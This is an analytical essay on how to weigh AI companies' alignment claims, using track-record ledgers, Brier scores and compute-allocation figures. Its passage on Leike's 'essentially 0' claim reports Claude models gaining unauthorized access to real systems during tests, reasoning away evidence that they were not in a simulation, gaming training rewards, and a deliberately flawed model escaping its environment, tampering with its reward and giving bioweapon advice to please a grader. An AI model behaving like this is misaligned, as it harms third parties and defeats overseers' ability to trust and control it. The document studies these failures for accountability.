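The difference can be large, as some invented figures show. Suppose a reader gives Anthropic's methods a 30% chance of aligning superintelligence, and a senior employee would say "AI could kill everyone" 40% of the time if the methods will work and 50% of the time if they won't. Hearing it should lower the reader's estimate only to about 26%. An employee would seldom say "we have no plan and aren't clearly on track" in either case. If the chances are 4% if the methods will work and 12% if they won't, hearing it should lower the estimate from 30% to about 13%. The second statement has more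 effect because a wish to market the company doesn't explain why an employee would say it.

Even an admission that "the method is not working" may serve the speaker's interest if it applies to everyone. A company that says nobody can reliably test advanced models looks no worse than its rivals, and may be asking for rules that bind them all. Readers can check whether the speaker names their own organization's methods, and whether the conclusion goes further than their employer would like.

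*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who had been at OpenAI for almost five years, is a good example. It warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that know when people are watching, and that future models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. This warning covers the whole field, so it is less damaging to OpenAI in particular. But the statement also argues that the remedy industry leaders were proposing, more carefully paced frontier development with outside oversight, would not adequately limit the long-term risk. An employee repeating the company's message would have endorsed that remedy.

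The speaker may also have an alternative to offer. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. According to the accompanying summary of his lectures, no available fix for models' cheating and lying is reliable yet. These doubts make ARC's backup plan look more valuable, but they also embarrass OpenAI, which depends on the methods he doubts and whose foundation has him on its board. His warning therefore runs only partly against his interest.

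## Comparing past statements with what happened

A speaker's interests suggest which way a statement is biased, but not by how much. The speaker's earlier statements can help a reader estimate the amount if enough of them can now be checked against what happened. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and company managers find out every quarter. People who make claims about solving alignment may wait years, so a reader has few outcomes to go on and needs to record them fairly.

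### Keeping a ledger

The first step is to choose which sources to search before knowing how things turned out. Someone who starts from the outcomes tends to remember the failures of companies they distrust and the successes of those they admire. A reader might instead go through every policy, blog post and long interview that a company's leaders published between 2022 and 2026, and copy out each claim about the future or about the company's results. Even a thorough search will miss private claims. Outsiders know that Leike's worried memo of early 2025 was too pessimistic only because he mentioned it later, and they can't tell how many other memos turned out better or worse.

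After recording what would count as failure for each claim, the reader checks what happened and marks each claim as met, missed, not yet due, or untestable. Untestable claims should stay on the list, because a speaker with three successes and twenty claims that nobody could check has a much weaker record than one with three successes and no other claims.

It helps if a second person judges the claims independently, because a reader who works alone may not notice how many verdicts could have gone the other way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had two people answer 480 yes/no questions about companies' behavior. The two agreed on only 76% of the answers at first, largely because the commitments were vague.

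Forecasts and promises belong in separate lists because forecasts are mainly evidence of a speaker's accuracy, and promises are mainly evidence of sincerity. A missed forecast suggests that the speaker judged badly, whereas people break promises because their priorities change, because they can't deliver, or because they never meant them. Goals fall somewhere in between, since a company that misses an ambitious goal may have neither predicted wrongly nor broken its word.

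### A ledger for December 2026

The table grades eleven claims by people inside and outside the companies. One comes from AI 2027, a series of essays by a group of forecasters on how AI might develop. The claims are too few and too selectively chosen to calculate a success rate for anyone.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2023 | Some version of OpenAI's plan will align superintelligence (85%) | Forecast | No date | Untestable so far |
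| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Goal | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Leike, 2023 | OpenAI's team has mostly built an automated alignment researcher | Goal | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Define safety level 4 by the time a model reaches level 3 | Promise | May 2025 | Missed as first worded |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability can reliably detect most problems in models | Goal | 2027 | Not yet due |
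| Leike, January 2026 | Agentic misalignment is "essentially 0" in recent Claude models | Report of results | Already true | Met on the original tests |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The company's account of how much its research was accelerating | Assessment | Already true | Understated, according to METR |
| Greenblatt | AI speeds up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Forecast | End of 2026 | Probably too low |
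| AI 2027 | AI systems improve themselves recursively | Forecast | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Christiano, 2026 | About a 10% risk of an AI takeover over the next year | Forecast | 2027 | Not yet due |
| MIRI, 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will cause extinction | Conditional forecast | When someone builds it | Not yet due |

Amodei's goal of detecting most of a model's problems by 2027 is open to interpretation. "By 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last. "Most" is harder to judge, because nobody can say what share of a model's problems a tool detects without knowing how many it has missed. Researchers could plant known problems in a model and count how many the tool finds, but natural problems might be harder to spot. Readers should choose a test before Anthropic announces a result.

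### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both of its leaders, Leike and the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had left. It is too early to mark the four-year goal as missed, because the deadline is still seven months away and the goal belonged to OpenAI, so other staff could in theory meet it. But the team's end is a good reason to expect a miss, and the reader should note it beside the entry.

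Leike told Filan in 2023 that the team was "accountable to that goal," but OpenAI no longer has such a team to announce a failure. This is one reason for outsiders to keep their own records.

The verdict in July 2027 could still depend on what counts as a solution. Leike said aligning superintelligence would require much more confidence than a set of tests could provide, so a company that declared the problem solved because its models had passed every test would not meet his standard. He hoped researchers might eventually find a way to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties (formal verification), or a training method with theoretical guarantees.

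Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, and he thought AI would have to take over at least 99% of the team's tasks to multiply its output greatly. The team no longer existed in 2026, so it missed the goal. It is less clear whether anyone else met it. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models at Anthropic. Alignment research is different work, but this finding makes it unlikely that Anthropic had automated 99% of it. Leike could also point out that in 2023 he made the goal conditional on AI being capable enough.

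In the same interview, Leike put the chance that some version of his plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% in 2022. Filan had just mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the plan a 15% chance. Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, while his own estimate had no deadline. If OpenAI misses its 2027 goal, that won't refute the 85%, and OpenAI's supporters can't use the 85% as evidence that Leike was confident about the date.

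### Checking the reasons behind a forecast

Readers can sometimes test the reasons for a forecast before they can test the forecast itself. Leike first wrote about his optimism in 2022, and he gave Filan five reasons for it the next year.

His prediction about language models has held up best. He expected them to become very good and to suit alignment research, because most of its tasks start and end with text. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own, and doing most of the transcript reading. It had also passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas.

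Leike also argued that researchers could measure their progress and so improve their methods step by step. They have done so, for example with automated auditing. But Anthropic has since warned investors that its ability to measure alignment may get worse, so Leike's argument may eventually stop holding.

Another reason was that the early evidence had been better than Leike expected. Language models already knew a great deal about what people value. Training on human feedback had worked so well that people preferred a small model trained this way to an ordinary model 100 times larger. Both observations were correct, but Leike said that this kind of training would not be enough for superintelligence.

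His argument that checking research is easier than doing it has had a more mixed record. It works when a task has a clear answer, but his team's failure to make much progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 suggests that checking may not be easy enough where alignment most depends on it. His remaining reason was that the team needed to align only an automated researcher of roughly human ability. No one can test that claim until they hand the rest of the problem to such a researcher.

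Leike's clearest success was a forecast of AI's abilities, which is a reason to take his next such forecast seriously. It is a much weaker reason to trust his forecasts about alignment, where the evidence so far is either mixed or about systems that people can still understand.

### What happened after "essentially 0"

Leike's January 2026 claim needs a second entry because he also drew a broader conclusion from the test result, that Anthropic had solid evidence it could manage misalignment while expanding reinforcement learning.

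Later events gave more reason to doubt the conclusion. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures.

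Anthropic called one of these failures motivated reasoning. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated. When the models found evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other failure was recklessness, since a model was willing to do real harm to complete an exercise.

The testers made mistakes too. They told Claude it had no internet access when it did, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. The company did not yet know how far the models understood that the systems were real.

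Whether these incidents contradict Leike depends on what "agentic misalignment" includes. If it means results on the tests his team was using, such as the blackmail scenario, the incidents don't affect his claim. If it covers any harmful action a model chooses while working as an agent, the rate in Claude models was clearly above zero by July. He was also describing models that existed in January, so later failures can't make his report false, though they do show that a reader would have been wrong to treat it as a forecast.

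Anthropic's account of its training is more useful for judging the broader conclusion. In February, a month after Leike's post, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them. Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

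To test how much this checking mattered, the company then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks and put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly.

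This gives some support to Leike's view that training choices can control misalignment. But Anthropic designed the experiment and benefits from the conclusion that its precautions worked. Needing a month-long overhaul also fits poorly with his remark that simple interventions are very effective. The fairest mark for the broader conclusion is "partly met," with a note that Anthropic wrote in August that "our models are not perfectly aligned."

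### When an outsider can check the company's account

Anthropic was unusually open about those incidents, but readers still had to rely on its description of them. An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal data can assess claims that other outsiders can't. METR did this for several of Anthropic's reports in 2026, and its verdicts varied.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, was fairly favorable. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes the use of a survey, because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to the survey's questions.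 It also points out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which Anthropic's argument had missed.

In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low," but a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company seemed less sure of this because models had outgrown its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed.

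METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In November it concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

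The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's August claim was false. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. The dates also differ, since the August report covered the period up to mid-July. METR's direct verdict on the report is better evidence, because METR had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data.

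Outsiders can't check that verdict. Anthropic could redact whatever it liked from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

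METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access.

The error matters for stated odds because faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, and anyone who relied on the August report would have overestimated that time. METR had now faulted Anthropic twice in 2026 for giving too little weight to acceleration, and both errors made the situation look safer. This could still be an honest mistake. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, though the team had less information than Anthropic at the time.

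### Forecasts from people who expect the worst

Critics of AI companies should also have to record their predictions and compare them with what happened. Greenblatt, an outsider who thinks the risk of an AI takeover could be very high, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's best estimate suggests that he too underestimated the speedup, although the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's.

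AI 2027 has done better at predicting the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts the world several months ahead of its timeline. One of its two endings has misaligned AI wiping out humanity, and being right about the pace doesn't make that ending more likely. The same caution applies to Leike, whose forecasts about AI's abilities were also better supported than his forecasts about alignment.

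Predictions of catastrophe are particularly hard to assess by their outcomes. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 1%, and a reader trusts them equally, then humanity surviving the decade should lower the reader's confidence that the first forecaster was the better judge only from 50% to about 48%, because both thought survival was likely. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Critics who point out every year that the world hasn't ended are therefore providing very little evidence against such predictions.

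MIRI's prediction is even harder to check, because it applies only once someone builds superintelligence. It is fairer to test pessimists on what they expect to see before then. Hubinger, for example, lowered his estimate of how likely models were to become misaligned just from learning to predict text, after larger models failed to show the problem. If pessimists name such signs in advance, readers can check their predictions before it is too late to matter.

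### What companies promised the White House

Promises are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In a large study, Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes/no indicators based on their wording. They gave a company a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that the company had met it.

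The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores.

These scores don't mean that companies broke almost half of their promises. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero on it, but a company with excellent security might not want to describe it. (The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one fits its other results, because only five companies scored any points and none scored all three.)

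High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking audio and images, mainly because those that didn't make such models received the points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, something they would want to tell customers anyway. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had changed their behavior because of the commitments, so even a kept promise may be weak evidence that a company is reliable.

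The study is even less informative about alignment. Only one indicator covers whether a company advances AI safety research, and the standard for passing was low. OpenAI received that point for a period in which it dissolved its superalignment team. OpenAI's 83% score is some evidence that it documents its policies better than most companies, but it isn't evidence about the company's chance of solving alignment.

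### When a company rewrites the promise

Organizations sometimes change a promise before anyone can check whether they kept it. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic defined only levels 2 and 3 and committed to define level 4 "by the time we reach ASL-3" (level 3). The commitment was meant to prevent the company from building more dangerous models before deciding how to recognize the next danger.

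In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined level 4 as promised. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that, since a revision in October 2024, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards and the company no longer had to define each one in advance.

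Anthropic later told Obsolete that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require level 4. But the original promise also called for "warning sign evaluations," tests that would show when a model was getting close, and the new policy didn't include these in detail. Anthropic could also argue that it never definitely reached level 3, since it had applied the protections as a precaution without establishing that Opus 4 needed them.

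The fairest approach is to record both versions of the promise. Anthropic missed the 2023 promise as originally worded, and the 2024 revision is a separate entry with its own date. If readers replaced the old wording with the new, a company could improve its record just by editing its promises. The record should also note that Anthropic made the change seven months before it released the model, and that its website linked to a marked-up document showing the difference. A company that revises a promise early and openly deserves more credit than one that revises it after breaking it.

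Obsolete found another promise that was hard to check. According to company documents reported by *Time*, an independent trust was to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. That raises doubts about whether the promise was kept, but readers would need to know who appointed each director to be sure.

In 2026, Anthropic also removed its pledge to halt development, so its framework has lost at least two of its original commitments. This gives readers a reason to discount the next one. They should consider both whether Anthropic will keep a promise as written and how likely it is to change or drop the promise before it comes due.

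### Scoring forecasts

When a speaker gave probabilities for several forecasts and the outcomes are known, a reader can calculate a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose a speaker gives five claims an 80% chance each, and three come true. Each success has a gap of 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, and each failure has a gap of 0.8, or 0.64 when squared. The score is:

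(3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.28

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the speaker's score. But five claims are weak evidence of poor calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated speaker, whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time in the long run, would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time.

A longer record with the same success rate would be much more revealing. The table compares a calibrated speaker with an overconfident one whose 80% claims come true only half the time. It assumes the reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely.

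| Claims made at 80% | Claims that came true | Brier score | Chance that a calibrated speaker does this badly or worse | Reader's estimate that the speaker is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.28 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.28 | 3% | 84% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.28 | 0.1% | 99% |

Investors appear to use managers' records in a similar way. The accounting researchers Amy Hutton and Phillip Stocken found that share prices react more strongly to a company's earnings forecasts when its earlier forecasts were accurate. Managers can build a reputation for accuracy within a few years because their forecasts can regularly be checked against results. Nobody has a comparable record on alignment. In the ledger above, only Leike and Christiano gave a probability for an event that bears directly on alignment, and neither forecast can be scored yet.

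Even a long record can mislead. The calculations in the table assume that the claims succeed or fail independently, but ten forecasts that all depend on the same training method may fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Speakers can also improve their scores by adding easy claims. If the speaker in the example made 15 more claims at 99% and all of them came true, the score would fall from 0.28 to 0.07, even though the forecasts that mattered were no better. The best comparison is between people who have forecast the same events.

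### Whose record it is, and what it covers

Staff changes make it hard to know whose record to use. Jan Leike made his 2023 forecasts at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. Those forecasts reflect his judgment, so they should count toward his record wherever he works. Whether OpenAI kept its promises should still count toward OpenAI's record, although it becomes less relevant as the people who made those promises leave.

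Training methods also change. Leike based his 2023 forecast on models that learned mainly from human feedback. By 2026 developers relied much more on reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, which produced the problems that Anthropic spent the spring trying to fix. His forecast about the older methods may have been sound when he made it and still be of little use for judging the newer ones.

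The hardest problem, which Anthropic raised in its 2023 essay, is that good results on current models may look the same whether or not the methods will work on superintelligence. A longer record of the same sort wouldn't help, because a company could be right about its models twenty times in a row and still be wrong about the first one that nobody understands.

A company's forecasts about its next model would be a better guide, provided it made them before training the model. If a company predicted how often each new model would deceive its overseers, and its predictions stayed accurate as the models became much more capable, readers would learn something about how well its understanding of current models applies to later ones. Companies already make broadly similar forecasts. For example, Anthropic gave METR its predictions of a future model's metrics, but METR was studying how fast capabilities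 were improving, and the public has not seen the figures.

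## Comparing what an organization says with where its resources go

Readers may wait years to learn whether a forecast about alignment was right, but organizations regularly decide how to divide their staff, money and computing power. Those decisions are evidence of what their leaders think is important, and they affect the chance of success. If a company calls alignment vital but gives its alignment researchers very little to work with, either it doesn't mean what it says or something is stopping it from acting on that view.

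### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can follow six kinds of resource, though none of them very well.

| Resource | Where outsiders can find out about it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (computing power) | Company disclosures, securities filings, outside estimates | Outsiders can estimate the total, but rarely how the company divides it |
| Staff | Job advertisements, professional profiles, news of departures | Teams change names, and people with the same title may do different work |
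| Budgets | Prospectuses, annual accounts | Companies seldom list safety spending separately |
| Publications | Research papers, safety reports | Companies keep some research private and publish the rest partly for publicity |
| Leaders' time | Interviews, essays, testimony to legislators | These show what leaders talk about, not how they spend the day |
| Release dates | Product announcements | A delay may have technical or commercial causes |

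Compute is probably the most revealing resource, because the largest companies don't have enough of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors its customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. An extra dollar might have earned less than that average, but chips used for safety experiments could clearly have made money serving customers.

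An organization's total compute is easier to estimate than the share used for alignment. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but an outside estimate like this can't show how much of that compute went to alignment.

Staff numbers are easier to find but harder to interpret. After its superalignment team lost both leaders in 2024, OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research division, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The team's headcount would have fallen from about 25 to zero whether the researchers continued the same work or moved to something else. Tracking what each researcher published next would have been more useful.

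### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment to the same team. When it announced the team and the four-year goal in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received close to that amount.

OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would use later. That was less than many people thought. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and gave alignment 20 of them, at five a year. If OpenAI was using 1,000 units a year by 2027, alignment's five would be 0.5% of the total.

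OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had received far less than 20% in OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed quarterly. Leaders had also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

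The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the first account is right, the team may have suffered because Sutskever lost his influence. The second makes it more likely that OpenAI never had a serious plan to deliver the compute.

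Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may have a grievance. But they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company by talking, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." The reporting doesn't show how often OpenAI granted other teams' requests. If it turned down nearly everyone, the refusals may only reflect a shortage of chips, though a shortage wouldn't explain why the team's regular budget was so small.

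OpenAI didn't reply to Kahn, but it gave US senators its own reading of the pledge later that summer. It wrote that it had committed the compute to "AI safety over a multi-year period," and that this had always meant safety work across the company rather than in one team. It said it was still upholding the commitment.

The original announcement partly supports this reading. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but also said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence. "AI safety" is a much broader category that could include stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice, so broadening the purpose made the promise much easier to keep.

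*Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses a New Yorker article that Farrow and Marantz wrote about Altman. According to Tech Brew, the article reported in 2026 that the team's share had been only about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Old chips do less work, so if the figure counts chips, and the old ones were a third as fast as the rest, 2% of the chips would have provided only about 0.7% of the computing power.

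The New Yorker's figure happens to match the first three years of the most lenient schedule Kahn's source described. OpenAI can therefore still say that the pledge isn't due until July 2027, and that other teams' safety work counts toward it. Outsiders can't disprove this without the company's records. But most people thought OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its compute to Leike and Sutskever's team, and it clearly missed that pledge.

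The shortfall is evidence about OpenAI's odds as well as its sincerity. Anyone who had counted on the compute when estimating OpenAI's chance of meeting its four-year goal should have lowered that estimate when Kahn's report came out.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

A pledge describes future spending, and companies rarely publish the resources they have used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, is an exception. One of its three subjects is how Anthropic divides its compute.

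Soni reported for Reuters that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the portion of that research carried out by AI itself, the safety share was 12%.

Some news reports got the second figure wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6–12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring." But the figures leave out the compute that serves customers, and safety work includes research as well as monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports both shares correctly and dates the sample week to July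 13–20.

If AI-driven research used 20% of Anthropic's R&D compute, for example, safety work within it used 12% of that 20%, or 2.4% of the total. The rest of the 6% overall safety share, 3.6% of the total, would have come from the other 80% of R&D compute, where the safety share would be 4.5%. AI-driven research can't have used more than half of the total, because 12% of more than half would exceed the 6% overall share. The safety share may be lower elsewhere because of the biggest training runs, if Anthropic didn't count them as AI-driven.

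Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. If, for example, another 10% of R&D compute served both aims equally, giving safety half the credit would raise its share from 6% to 11%. But Anthropic's rule covers only the equal cases, so the company still had to judge whether other projects mainly advanced safety or capability.

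One week is also a small sample. A big training run could have lowered the safety share that week, or safety tests before a release could have raised it. The week ended ten days before Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, so the company may have changed its priorities since. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, which should eventually show whether that week in July was typical.

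Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in a draft prospectus reviewed by Reuters, the Indian Express reports. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

According to the public filing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If safety work got 6% of that, it received about $360 million in six months. The true amount could be quite different, because the 6% share comes from one week in July, after those six months, and because the calculation counts all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude as research. It also leaves out salaries.

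Anthropic has promised to spend far more in future. The draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing and infrastructure obligations over the coming decade, about 80% of which the company could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic redacted the total in the public version of October 26. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion, some of them conditional. In a filing of November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

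These totals cover different things, and none shows what safety researchers will get. But if Anthropic spent the smallest total the way it spent its money in early 2026, with about two-thirds going to research and internal use and 6% of that going to safety, safety work would receive about $21 billion.

### Share and amount

A company that gives safety a smaller share of its resources can still give it more in total. A company that gives safety 20% of 100 units provides 20 units, while one that gives it 6% of 1,000 provides 60. Safety researchers at the second company can run three times as many experiments of the same size.

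The share is better evidence of how a company ranks safety against its other work. The first company has 80 units left for everything else, or four for each unit that goes to safety. The second has 940, or almost 16 for each.

The nature of the problem determines which figure matters more for success. If aligning superintelligence takes a fixed amount of research, 60 units are better than 20. If every advance in capability creates new safety problems, the second company may fall further behind on them even though it does more safety research.

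When an organization grows fast, the amount it spends on safety can rise while safety's share of its spending falls. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A company whose total spending grew that fast could cut safety's share from 20% to 6% and still spend about 15% more on it.

Safety's share of R&D compute can also rise without any new safety work. If the company with 1,000 units of R&D compute moved 500 of them from capability research to serving customers, its 60 units of safety compute would go from 6% of the R&D total to 12%. That might still reduce the danger by slowing capability research, but safety researchers would have no more compute than before.

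It therefore matters where extra safety compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

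In the baseline version of Gan's model, taking compute from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The model assumes that more compute produces more safety knowledge, so the benefit would be smaller if researchers were short of good ideas.

### Why a share might be low

A company might give safety a small share of its compute for several reasons, which have different implications for its hopeful statements about alignment.

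| Explanation | What would support it | What it would mean for the company's hopeful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment looks easy | Safety teams say they have all they need, and leaders cut their budgets after good results | Leaders believe what they say, but they may be wrong |
| Safety research needs people more than compute | Safety has a much larger share of research staff than of compute | The low share is little reason to doubt them |
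| Competition forces the choice | The share rises when rivals slow down or fall behind | Leaders may be sincere, but they can't do all they think necessary |
| Safety ranks low | Leaders refuse safety teams' requests while other teams' compute grows | Both the sincerity and the odds need discounting |

It is hard to believe that Anthropic spends 6% because alignment looks easy, given Hubinger's admission that it had no plan yet for superintelligence.

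The second explanation is more plausible. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, more chips might not have helped Leike's team with the fuzzy tasks of 2025, because the team didn't know why it was making so little progress. The most useful missing figure is the share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety. If it were 25%, the low compute share would seem to reflect the nature of safety work, but this explanation would be much weaker if the share of researchers were also about 6%.

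Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a lack of money wouldn't explain a low share of staff working on alignment, though a lack of qualified applicants might. Neither explains why OpenAI's superalignment team didn't get the extra compute it asked for.

Anthropic's filings give some support to the third explanation. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive customer use and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Mowshowitz reads the public version as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down on its own.

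Competition is also a convenient excuse, because every company has rivals to blame, but readers can test the explanation. In its September post, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if AI companies coordinated on slowing down. Readers could ask the company now what safety share it would aim for in that case, and compare the answer with what it does if an agreement comes. If competition is what keeps the share down, the share should also rise when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, even without an agreement.

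The best test of whether safety ranks low at a company is how it allocates new capacity. Suppose its R&D compute grows from 1,000 units to 1,500, and safety's part grows from 60 to 65. Safety's share of the total falls only from 6% to 4.3%, but safety got just 1% of the new compute. The split of new compute is more informative because someone had to decide it recently, whereas old budgets may reflect decisions that haven't been reconsidered. The refusals at OpenAI are informative for the same reason.

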